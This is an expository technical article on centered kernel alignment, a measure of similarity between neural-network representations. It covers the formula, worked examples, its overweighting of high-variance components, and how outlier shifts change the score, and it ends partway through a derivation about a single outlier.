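# When Centered Kernel Alignment Misleads: Outliers, Dominant Directions and Scores That Change Without the Function

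## What CKA computes and how it is used

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two neural network layers represent the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The layers can belong to the same network or to different ones, and they can have different numbers of neurons. Statisticians have known the simplest version of CKA since the 1970s as the RV coefficient, and machine learning researchers later used the statistic to compare kernels, which are functions that score how alike two data points are. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed using it to compare neural networks. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, count it among the most widely used metrics for this purpose.

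A layer turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations, with one number per neuron. Running 10,000 images through a layer of 512 neurons gives a table with 10,000 rows and 512 columns. Comparing two such tables column by column doesn't work, because neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, even if the networks share an architecture and differ only in the random numbers that set their starting weights (the "seed"). *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) names two further difficulties: the tables are very large, and an important feature may depend on many neurons at once. CKA works from the rows, which do correspond, since row 1 belongs to the same image in both tables.

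### Building the score

Let X be the table for one layer, with n rows for the inputs and p₁ columns for the neurons, and let Y be the table for the other layer, with the same n inputs and p₂ neurons. We first center each table by subtracting from every column its mean, so that each neuron's activations average to zero. From here on, "representation" means this centered matrix.

CKA next measures how similar each pair of inputs is within a layer by computing the Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ. This is an n by n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activation vectors of inputs i and j. The entry is large and positive when both inputs move the layer's activations away from their average in the same direction, and negative when they move them in opposite directions. The other layer's Gram matrix, L = YYᵀ, is also n by n whatever the number of neurons, so K and L can be compared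 even though the columns of X and Y don't match. Neuroscientists compare brain areas in much the same way, using representational similarity analysis.

To see how far the two Gram matrices agree, multiply them cell by cell and add up the products. Up to a constant, this is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KL) / (n − 1)²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For kernels that do not come from centered activations, the formula is tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)², where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the centering matrix. Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are statistically independent.

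HSIC has one inconvenience, which is that it depends on the units. Double every activation in X and HSIC becomes four times as large. CKA removes the dependence by dividing:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices when each is written out as a list of n² numbers. It reaches 1 only when one matrix is a multiple of the other, and it can't fall below 0, because Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues.

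The linear version has a second form that starts from neurons instead of inputs. Since tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F, where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of all squared entries of a matrix,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F )

Each entry of XᵀY is, up to a constant, the covariance between one neuron of X and one neuron of Y. Comparing all pairs of inputs therefore gives the same number as comparing all pairs of neurons, so one can use whichever matrices are smaller.

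### A worked example

Take four inputs, A to D, a layer X with two neurons and a layer Y with three. Suppose the first neuron of X has the activations 4, 4, 0 and 0. Its mean is 2, so centering turns them into 2, 2, −2 and −2. After the same step for every neuron, the representations are:

| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
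| B | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In X, input A lies near B and C lies near D. In Y all four inputs are equally far apart. The Gram matrices are:

```
K =  5   3  −3  −5        L =  3  −1  −1  −1
     3   5  −5  −3            −1   3  −1  −1
    −3  −5   5   3            −1  −1   3  −1
    −5  −3   3   5            −1  −1  −1   3
```

Now multiply cell by cell. The four diagonal cells give 4 × (5 × 3) = 60. The other cells of K add up to −20, and each of them meets a −1 in L, which gives another 20. The total is 80. The squared entries of K add up to 272 and those of L to 48, and the factor (n − 1)² cancels, so

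CKA = 80 / √(272 × 48) ≈ 0.70

The other form agrees. The only nonzero entries of XᵀY are 8 and 4, and 64 + 16 is again 80.

### What leaves the score unchanged

Multiplying X by any orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects the cloud of points but leaves CKA unchanged, because the new Gram matrix, XQQᵀXᵀ, equals XXᵀ. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Multiplying all activations by the same positive number also leaves CKA unchanged, because the normalization cancels it, and centering removes any vector added to every input's activations.

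An invertible linear map can change the CKA score. In the example, doubling the second neuron of X while leaving the first unchanged raises CKA with Y from 0.70 to 0.82, and CKA between X and its stretched copy is 0.86 instead of 1. Yet the next layer of the network could cancel the stretch by halving its weights on that neuron. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a good measure should be unaffected by any invertible linear map, because such a map need not alter how the network operates.

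Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against that view, and the first is a theorem. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs (p ≥ n), and take two representations X and Y of that size, both of rank n. Add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same with Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and the top n rows of X′A = Y′ give XA = Y, so an invertible linear map turns X into Y. If a similarity measure s is unchanged by such maps, then s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third representation Z, so every rank-n representation of this size gets the same score against Z. (With centered data, this holds with one neuron fewer. An invertible linear map can turn the earlier three-neuron layer Y into any other three-neuron representation of full rank on those four inputs.) Convolutional networks often meet the theorem's condition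 because they have layers with more neurons than the data set has examples.

Their other argument is about training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step, is affected by stretching because, in the linear case, it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different seeds also end up with similar large principal components, the directions along which their activations vary most. A measure that ignores stretching gives the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones, which Kornblith and colleagues considered a drawback.

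The theorem is correct but narrow. It does not apply with 50,000 images and 64 neurons, where the preference for CKA rests entirely on the premise that directions with more variance deserve more weight. Much of the later criticism concerns that premise.

### Variants and neighbouring measures

Linear CKA scores the similarity of two inputs with a dot product, but other kernels can be used instead. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is near 1 for inputs that are close together and near 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close, and Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. They found little difference between the RBF and linear versions in most experiments. That is probably why nearly everyone afterwards used the linear one, a pattern Davari, Horoi and colleagues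 (2022) point out in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the RBF version for its main CKA curve, which compares a model's activations when the same abstract rule appears in two vocabularies with no words in common.

Computing CKA on a whole data set means holding all activations in memory. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compute HSIC on minibatches of 256 inputs and average the results before normalizing. The ordinary HSIC formula gives a value that depends on the batch size, so they use an estimator that avoids this by never pairing an input with itself.

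Several other measures come up again and again beside CKA:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then a further pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. CCA ignores all invertible linear maps, and in the worked example it gives a perfect 1.
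- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which a correlation counts for more if its direction accounts for more of the layer's original activations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed it in 2018 to make CCA less sensitive to noise.
- The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains between two representations after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Its square is ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values; the numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of those same singular values. For the example (with a third, always silent neuron added to X) the squared distance is 20 + 12 − 24 = 8.
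- A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations while the network itself stays frozen. Its accuracy shows what a simple readout can extract from the layer. Unlike the other measures here, it needs labels.

Researchers usually present CKA as a heatmap, a grid in which each cell's colour shows the score for one pair of layers, which makes patterns easy to see. For instance, the heatmaps of the residual networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied show a checkerboard, because layers just after a skip connection resemble one another more than they resemble the layers in between.

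### What researchers have concluded from it

CKA owes its popularity largely to one test. Kornblith and colleagues reasoned that if two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their seed, then the layer most similar to layer 5 of one ought to be layer 5 of the other. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often each measure found the right partner. They then repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, taking the activations at four different points within each sublayer. The numbers are percentages of correct matches:

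| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, after layer norm | Transformer, after scaling | Transformer, after attention or feed-forward step | Transformer, after residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 of median distance) | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
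| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |

Linear CKA wins easily on the convolutional network, but it does worse than plain CCA at three of the four points on the Transformers. The 99.3% that later papers rely on comes from one small convolutional architecture, and the Transformer results, reported in an appendix, give much less reason to prefer linear CKA.

Kornblith and colleagues also concluded from CKA that wider networks learn more similar representations than narrow ones, and that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, have similar early layers. In a network eight times as deep as their basic one, more than half of the layers were almost the same as the last, according to CKA. Linear probes supported this last finding, as their accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

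Nguyen and colleagues later used CKA to compare wide networks with deep ones. They found that in both, once a network is large relative to its training set, the heatmap shows a big square of near-identical layers, which they named the block structure. Raghu and colleagues used CKA in 2021 to argue that vision transformers, image models that use attention in place of convolution, have more uniform representations across layers than convolutional networks do. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) applied CKA to networks that lose an old skill while learning a new one, and traced most of the loss to the deeper layers. Davari and colleagues list more studies that use CKA.

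Researchers have also applied CKA to language models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) computes CKA for each layer of a model before and after fine-tuning, and finds the largest changes in the later layers. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to compare a model's activations on the same question under different system prompts, with one matrix row for each token of the text. It also uses Procrustes analysis and direct interventions on the activations as further checks.

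*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses CKA to score machine unlearning, which aims to remove one class of data from a trained model without retraining it. One version of the score, which needs no retrained model, compares the model before and after unlearning. It is the harmonic mean of CKA on the data the model should keep and 1 − CKA on the data it should forget. Low CKA on the forgotten class therefore counts as forgetting, even if the change that lowered it removed no information.

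### Similar geometry and similar behaviour

CKA measures how closely the arrangement of inputs in one layer matches their arrangement in another, ignoring rotation and overall size. It does not measure whether the two layers support the same behaviour. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls the first property representational similarity and the second functional similarity. According to the survey, if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the difference. But networks with the same outputs may still have quite different internal representations.

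Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this exactly in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, whose output for an input x is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every x. But the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, and their Gram matrix generally changes too, unless Q only rotates and rescales them. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations of a few items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. Conversely, changing W₂ while keeping the hidden layer fixed gives a different function with the same representation.

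For networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights, however, the training data alone determine the hidden Gram matrix, so CKA between any two of these networks on those data is 1. How much geometry varies in practice among networks that behave the same way depends on which solutions training reaches, which is an empirical question.

Researchers use "behaviour" to mean a network's outputs on each input, its overall accuracy, the accuracy of a linear probe on one layer, or accuracy on data unlike the training data. Two networks can agree on one of these and differ on another. For example, both may classify 90% of the test images correctly but get different images wrong.

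Geometry and outputs can diverge in current language models without any special construction. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems and computed linear CKA for 91 pairs of models. Pairs scored lower on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906) than on problems where their answers differed (0.951), the opposite of what we would expect if geometry followed behaviour. Difficulty may explain part of this, since CKA was also higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Even so, two models can evidently score 0.95 and give different answers.

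## Why a few high-variance directions set the score

CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, but its definition doesn't show how much more, because a Gram matrix adds all the directions together. Splitting each representation into its principal components shows the weights.

### CKA as a sum over components

Each principal component of X has a variance, λᵢ, and assigns every input a position, which is how far the input's activation vector reaches in that direction. Write the n positions as a list, scale the list to length 1, and call it uᵢ. For Y, call the variances μⱼ and the unit lists wⱼ. (Strictly, λᵢ is an eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is n − 1 times the variance, but that factor cancels.) The Gram matrix of X is then the sum of the matrices λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, and the Gram matrix of Y is the sum of the matrices μⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ. Putting both sums into the definition of CKA gives a form that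 Kornblith and colleagues derived:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / ( √Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ² )

The factor ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions on component i of X and on component j of Y. It is 1 if the two components arrange the inputs identically or as mirror images, and 0 if the positions are uncorrelated. The factor λᵢμⱼ weights this agreement. The denominator normalizes the score and contains only variances, so it does not depend on whether the layers agree.

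If we set every weight to 1 and divide by the number of components in the smaller layer, we get the mean squared correlation of CCA. Linear CKA is therefore a weighted CCA in which each pair of directions counts in proportion to the variance along both. Kornblith and colleagues noted that other weightings might suit some settings better, but left them to future work.

In the four-input example from the previous section, the two neurons of X are already its principal components, with λ = 16 and 4, and the three neurons of Y all have μ = 4. The first component of X arranges the inputs exactly as the first neuron of Y does, and the second component matches the second neuron. The numerator is 16 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 80, as before, and the first component contributes 64 of the 80.

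If we compare X with itself, each component matches itself perfectly and no other component, so the numerator is Σλᵢ². A component with ten times the variance of another therefore contributes a hundred times as much. The same happens between two different layers that share a large component, because each match is weighted by the product of the two variances. If the component is large in only one layer, it contributes ten times as much.

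### Deleting components

A simple way to see what this squaring does is to delete components and recompute the score. Let X₍ₖ₎ be a copy of X that keeps only the top k components. The components that remain are the same as in X, so the numerator is the sum of λ² over the top k. The denominator is √Σλ² times the square root of that same partial sum, and dividing gives

CKA(X, X₍ₖ₎) = √( Σ over the top k of λᵢ² / Σ over all of λᵢ² )

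Suppose a representation has one component of variance 100 and 99 components of variance 1. Deleting the 99 small components removes about half of the total variance (99 of 199 units), but the CKA between the reduced and original representations is still √(10,000 / 10,099) = 0.995.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which the previous section introduced, has a counterpart that also runs from 0 to 1: ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F), known as the normalized Bures similarity. For the truncated copy the same derivation goes through with λ in place of λ²:

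Procrustes similarity(X, X₍ₖ₎) = √( Σ over the top k of λᵢ / Σ over all of λᵢ )

In the example this is √(100 / 199) = 0.71. The derivation works for any set of surviving components, so we can also delete the large one and keep the 99. We can also replace components instead of deleting them, using new ones of the same variance that are uncorrelated with everything in X. This represents two networks that share some directions and have nothing in common on the rest, and it removes the square roots from both formulas.

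| Change to the representation | CKA with the original | Procrustes similarity with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 99 small components | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| Delete the one large component | 0.099 | 0.71 |
| Replace the 99 small components with unrelated ones | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| Replace the large component with an unrelated one | 0.010 | 0.50 |

Each change affects about half the variance, and the Procrustes similarity reflects this. CKA barely changes in two cases and drops sharply in the other two. The third row is the most troubling for anyone comparing separately trained networks, because the two representations agree on only one direction out of a hundred, yet their CKA is 0.99.

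How closely a layer resembles this example depends on its spectrum, the list of its component variances. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², summarizes the spectrum by estimating how many directions carry most of the variance. It equals the number of components when all the variances are equal, and in this example it is 3.9 out of 100. With equal variances, the problem largely goes away, and deleting half the components lowers both CKA and the Procrustes similarity to 0.71.

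Real spectra tend to lie between these extremes. *Geometric Stability* (2026) uses synthetic data whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and deletes components starting with the largest. For a long spectrum like this, the formula above predicts that deleting just the first component lowers CKA to about 0.28, although 39% of the variance remains. The experiment found the same sharp fall, and after 30 deletions CKA (in a version corrected for sample bias) was near zero or negative. Keeping only the first component would give a CKA of 0.96. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) deleted components from the language model BERT starting with the smallest, and CKA was also slow to fall.

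### Singular values and their squares

Ding and colleagues also compared the measures on a case simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose two representations have exactly the same components and differ only in how far the data spread along each. Both can then be written as diagonal matrices, with singular values σᵢ for one and τᵢ for the other. A singular value is the square root of λ, so it measures spread and not variance. The squared Procrustes distance becomes Σ(σᵢ − τᵢ)², the sum of squared differences between the spreads. CKA becomes

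Σσᵢ²τᵢ² / ( √Σσᵢ⁴ · √Στᵢ⁴ )

which is the cosine between the two lists of *squared* singular values. CCA gives a perfect score whatever the values are, provided none is zero.

For instance, suppose one representation has singular values 10 and 1, and the other has 10 and 3. The second direction has nine times as much variance in the second representation as in the first, yet CKA is 0.997. The Procrustes similarity is 0.982, almost six times as far from 1. Ding and colleagues suggested that CKA's insensitivity to moderate differences may be one reason it tracks some functional differences poorly. The calculation can't show that, because it doesn't show whether the moderate differences matter to the network.

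Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) made a related calculation in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They replaced a single component, k, with random noise of the same variance, λₖ. If there are enough inputs for the noise to be nearly uncorrelated with the other components, CKA with the original drops by λₖ² / Σλᵢ², which is quadratic in that variance, and the Procrustes similarity drops by λₖ / Σλᵢ, which is linear. They checked both predictions on recordings from five experiments on monkeys, and the measured scores followed them closely.

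### Synthetic data with high scores

In their main experiment, Cloos and colleagues raised the similarity score from near zero and observed what emerged in the representation, rather than damaging a representation and watching the score fall. They did this because, when they compared recurrent neural networks with monkey recordings, the common similarity measures disagreed about which networks most resembled the brain, and it was unclear what counted as a good score.

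The five recordings came from the prefrontal cortex, the frontal eye field, the motor cortex and two levels of the visual system. For each recording, Cloos and colleagues filled a table of the same shape with Gaussian noise, then adjusted its entries by gradient ascent until its similarity score with the recording was close to 1. They repeated this for several measures, including CKA, linear regression (how well a linear map from the synthetic data predicts the recording) and angular Procrustes, which converts the Procrustes similarity into an angle and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

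Along the way they tracked how well the synthetic data predicted each principal component of the recording, and how accurately a linear classifier could decode a task variable from the synthetic data. In two of the experiments, for example, monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and the variable was whether the monkeys had been told to attend to the colour or the motion.

The first experiment used an artificial target with only two components and optimized synthetic data to resemble it under CKA, linear regression or angular Procrustes. When the two components had equal variance, the data captured both at about the same rate under all three measures. When the second component had less variance, the data still captured it fairly early under angular Procrustes, but only once the score was already high under CKA and linear regression. With brain recordings as the target, the data also captured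 the largest component first and the smaller ones later. At any given score, the data optimized for angular Procrustes contained more of the small components than the data optimized for CKA.

When Cloos and colleagues replaced a recording with random Gaussian data that had the same component variances, the components appeared at nearly the same scores, so this order doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to brains.

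The order matters because, in the decoding results, recovering the task variables in full required several components of the recordings. Data that reproduce only the largest components can therefore score well and still lack information needed to decode those variables. In the frontal eye field recording, synthetic data optimized for CKA never came close to the decoding accuracy of the real data, even with scores near 1. The same was true of data optimized for linear regression without regularization or cross-validation.

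No single threshold for a "good" similarity score would have worked across the measures or the recordings that Cloos and colleagues tested. They noted the score at which decoding accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its level in the real recording. In the prefrontal recording, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, a score above 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal recording, but the frontal eye field recording needed more than 0.8.

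Some of the gap between CKA and angular Procrustes comes from scale. Converting a score to an angle stretches the top of the range, so a CKA of 0.995 becomes 0.94, but the ranking of pairs stays the same. The angular version of CKA that Cloos and colleagues included appeared more sensitive to small components than ordinary CKA. But rescaling doesn't change the fact that CKA depends on λ² and Procrustes on λ, and it can't add task information to data that score near 1 without it.

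A more serious reservation is that trained networks are not produced this way. An optimizer that can set every entry of a table freely will raise the score by whatever route is easiest, and Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect the behaviour of the optimizer as well as that of the measure. The experiment shows that a representation can have a high CKA score while lacking task information, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

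In a final experiment, they optimized two measures at once to find which combinations of scores are possible. For the frontal eye field recording, a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

### The case for weighting by variance

The natural defence of CKA is that small components are mostly noise and should be neglected. Kornblith and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and checked, for each component of the first network's Gram matrix, whether the second network's Gram matrix stretched and rotated it in the same way. It did so only for the largest components, and the shared part had far fewer dimensions than the layer had neurons. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the networks shared about 10 dimensions, as many as there are classes.

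A measure meant to find corresponding layers therefore benefits from concentrating on the large components. But the smaller ones may contain whatever makes one network behave differently from another, which is what some users of CKA want to detect.

A high-variance direction can also be noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyzes two representations that are identical except for strong, task-irrelevant noise in one of them. As the noise grows, CKA falls to roughly √(r/n), where r is the participation ratio of the shared part and n is the number of data points. With r = 10 and n = 1,000, that is 0.1. The task information lies in the low-variance directions of the noisy representation, so the two systems look nearly unrelated under CKA.

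A better defence starts from the fact that later parts of a network, or of a brain, have to read information out of a layer. We might therefore call two layers similar if the same readout tasks produce similar results on both. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that CKA measures this similarity for a particular kind of readout and collection of tasks.

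A task, in their framework, is a target vector z with one number for each input. A linear readout with weights w produces the signal Xw. Choose w to make the signal line up with the target while keeping the weights small, by maximizing

(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2) ‖w‖²

where b > 0 sets the cost of large weights. The best weights are w* = Xᵀz / (nb), and the signal they produce is Xw* = XXᵀz / (nb), which is the Gram matrix K applied to the target, up to a constant. The other layer produces Lz in the same way. The agreement between the two signals is their dot product, zᵀKLz.

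If the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, so that E[zzᵀ] = I, the agreement averaged over many tasks is tr(KL), the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the square root of each layer's average agreement with itself gives CKA exactly, and the constant b cancels. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same result for an unnormalized relative of CKA, which equals the average distance between the two signals over random tasks.

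This justification explains the weights instead of assuming them. A direction with little variance needs large readout weights to produce a strong signal, and this readout is penalized for large weights. The part of the target along component i is multiplied by λᵢ, so the dot product of two such signals multiplies their variances.

The first condition for this justification is a large penalty on the weights. Harvey and colleagues show that ordinary least squares, which has no penalty and picks the weights that best fit the target, gives CCA instead (given invertible covariances and equal numbers of neurons). Ridge regression, which adds a penalty ρ on the size of the weights, falls between CCA and CKA. It multiplies the part of the target along component i by λᵢ / (λᵢ + nρ). When nρ is far above the largest λ, these factors are nearly proportional to the variances, which gives CKA. When nρ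 is far below the smallest λ, the factors are all close to 1.

The earlier representation, with one component of variance 100 and 99 of variance 1, shows how much this matters. With nρ = 1, the large component gets a factor of 0.99 and each small one a factor of 0.50, and the normalized agreement between the original and the copy without its 99 small components is 0.20. With CKA's readout it was 0.995. Both numbers correctly describe the average agreement of optimal linear readouts. They differ because the small directions contribute much more to the readout with nρ = 1 than to CKA's.

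The right choice depends on the system. Harvey and colleagues point out that signal size matters if the readout unit is noisy, as a biological neuron is, and that strong synapses take a lot of resources to build and maintain. Under those conditions, a low-variance direction is hard to use. The next layer of an artificial network usually has no such noise, and training can give it large weights wherever they help.

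The other condition, E[zzᵀ] = I, concerns the tasks. It means that the target for one photograph of a cat is uncorrelated with the target for another. But real tasks give similar inputs similar targets, and a network performs only a few tasks, not an average over all of them. Harvey and colleagues sketch a generalization that describes the tasks with a matrix K_z = E[zzᵀ], so that the average agreement becomes tr(K K_z L). If every task of interest has a target along one of the 99 deleted components, the original yields a signal for each task and the truncated copy yields none, whatever their CKA.

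The same framework explains why Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score implies a high CKA score, but not the reverse. Harvey and colleagues derived bounds relating the Procrustes distance to the average distance between readouts. If the Procrustes distance is small, the readouts must be close. Close readouts guarantee a small Procrustes distance only if the difference between the two Gram matrices has a low participation ratio, meaning it is concentrated in a few directions. In the truncation example, the difference is spread evenly over 99 directions. These small disagreements add up in the Procrustes distance but barely affect CKA.

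The readout interpretation concerns only what someone could decode from a layer, not how the network computes it. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) accepts this interpretation for CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis, and adds that these measures were never meant to show that two systems use the same mechanism.

### When a small direction carries what the task needs

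We can test whether trained networks put important information in low-variance directions. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to compute two features, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one particular input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The two features were statistically independent and equally important to the task.

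By the end of training, the networks got both features right on every held-out example, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the outputs. A plot of the top two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature barely affects these clusters and appears in later components. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the networks had learned it, and grew fastest while they were learning the hard feature.

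Timing explains only part of the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. They found similar biases in convolutional networks and Transformers, although some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task weakened or reversed them.

Suppose the easy feature had ten times the variance of the hard one and nothing else varied. If the hard feature were deleted from the layer, CKA with the original layer would still be √(100/101) = 0.995, but any classifier trained on what remained would do no better than chance at telling odd from even. The intact network's output layer reads the hard feature perfectly, so the direction is usable. A heavy penalty on weights would justify neglecting that direction, but this network does not fit that assumption. Lampinen (2025) argues in *Representation biases* that the same imbalance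 can mislead principal component analysis, regression and representational similarity analysis when neuroscientists compare models with brains.

The weighting may shift scores without overturning a result. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain regions with models as people viewed scenes, first by correlating the similarities between inputs and then with CKA. CKA gave higher alignment than the first analysis in a higher visual area, where a few components tend to dominate, and lower alignment in early visual cortex, whose responses spread over many finer dimensions. The scores from the two measures still correlated at 0.91 across regions, so the overall pattern was similar, but a claim about how strongly early visual cortex matches a model would have depended on the measure.

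## How moving a few points lowers the score

The previous section covered deleting or replacing directions in a representation. A representation can also gain a direction, for instance when a network pushes some inputs away from the rest. Centering cancels any shift that all inputs share, which is why Cortes and colleagues added it to kernel alignment in 2012, according to *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025). It doesn't cancel a shift that affects only some inputs.

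Davari and colleagues call such a move a subset translation and worked out exactly how it changes linear CKA when the points move very far. Exact results like this are scarce. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) notes that very few studies have characterized CKA on representations whose structure is known in advance.

### The theorem and where it comes from

Take a centered representation X of n inputs. Leave a set S of them in place, making up a fraction ρ of the total, and move all the others by a distance c along a unit vector v. Theorem 1 of Davari and colleagues states that as c grows without limit,

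CKA(X, moved copy) → [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √(participation ratio of X)

Here ‖mean of S‖ is the distance from the average of the unmoved points to the centre of the whole cloud, and the mean of ‖x‖² is the total variance. Everything on the right describes X before the move, and the direction v doesn't appear there.

Davari and colleagues prove this by sorting pairs of inputs into three kinds (both moved, neither moved, one moved) and keeping the terms with the highest power of c. Matrices give a shorter route. Let a be a list of n numbers that marks the moved inputs, with a 1 for each input that moves and a 0 for each that stays. Centering turns these into ρ and −(1 − ρ). The moved copy, once centered, is Y = X + c·avᵀ, and its Gram matrix is

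L = K + c·(Xv aᵀ + a (Xv)ᵀ) + c²·aaᵀ

For large c the last term dominates. CKA ignores overall scale, so in the limit we can replace L with aaᵀ. This rank-one matrix contains no information about X except which inputs moved. Its entry is ρ² for two moved inputs, (1 − ρ)² for two that stayed, and −ρ(1 − ρ) for one of each.

The limit is therefore aᵀKa / (‖a‖² · ‖K‖_F). Three substitutions simplify it. The vector Xᵀa is nρ(1 − ρ) times the difference between the two groups' means, ‖a‖² is nρ(1 − ρ), and ‖K‖_F is n√Σλ², where λ now stands for the variance itself (the eigenvalue of K divided by n). This gives

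limit = ρ(1 − ρ) · ‖difference of the two group means‖² / √Σλ²

This limit equals the theorem's expression because, in centered data, the mean of one group fixes the mean of the other. Its numerator is the variance in the original representation that group membership accounts for. The limit is high if the two groups were already far apart in X and 0 if their means coincided. It cannot exceed λ₁/√Σλ², where λ₁ is the largest variance.

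The four inputs from the first section show how much the choice of points matters. Their activations in X were (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the variances λ are 4 and 1, and √Σλ² = √17 ≈ 4.12.

| Inputs that move | Difference of group means | Limit of CKA |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | (4, 0) | 0.97 |
| B and D | (0, 2) | 0.24 |
| A and D | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D alone | (8/3, 4/3) | 0.40 |

Moving C and D, even infinitely far, hardly changes the score, because X's main direction already separates them from A and B. Moving A and D instead removes the measured similarity entirely.

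The three ways of splitting the inputs into pairs have an average limit of 0.40, the same as for moving one input. The averages match because averaging aaᵀ/‖a‖² over every choice of a given number of moved inputs gives the centering matrix H divided by n − 1, whatever that number is. The average limit is therefore always √(participation ratio) / (n − 1). For 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, it is 0.005, so moving an arbitrary set of inputs far enough brings CKA almost to zero.

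### An outlier in one representation only

Corollary 3 applies the theorem to a single input. Suppose two networks place 10,000 images identically, except that one of the networks sends one image far away from all the others. Moving one point in one direction has the same effect, after centering, as moving all the other points in the opposite direction, so the theorem covers this case with ρ = 1/n. If the image's activation vector was originally x̂, the limit is

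[1 / (n − 1)] · ‖x̂‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √(participation ratio)

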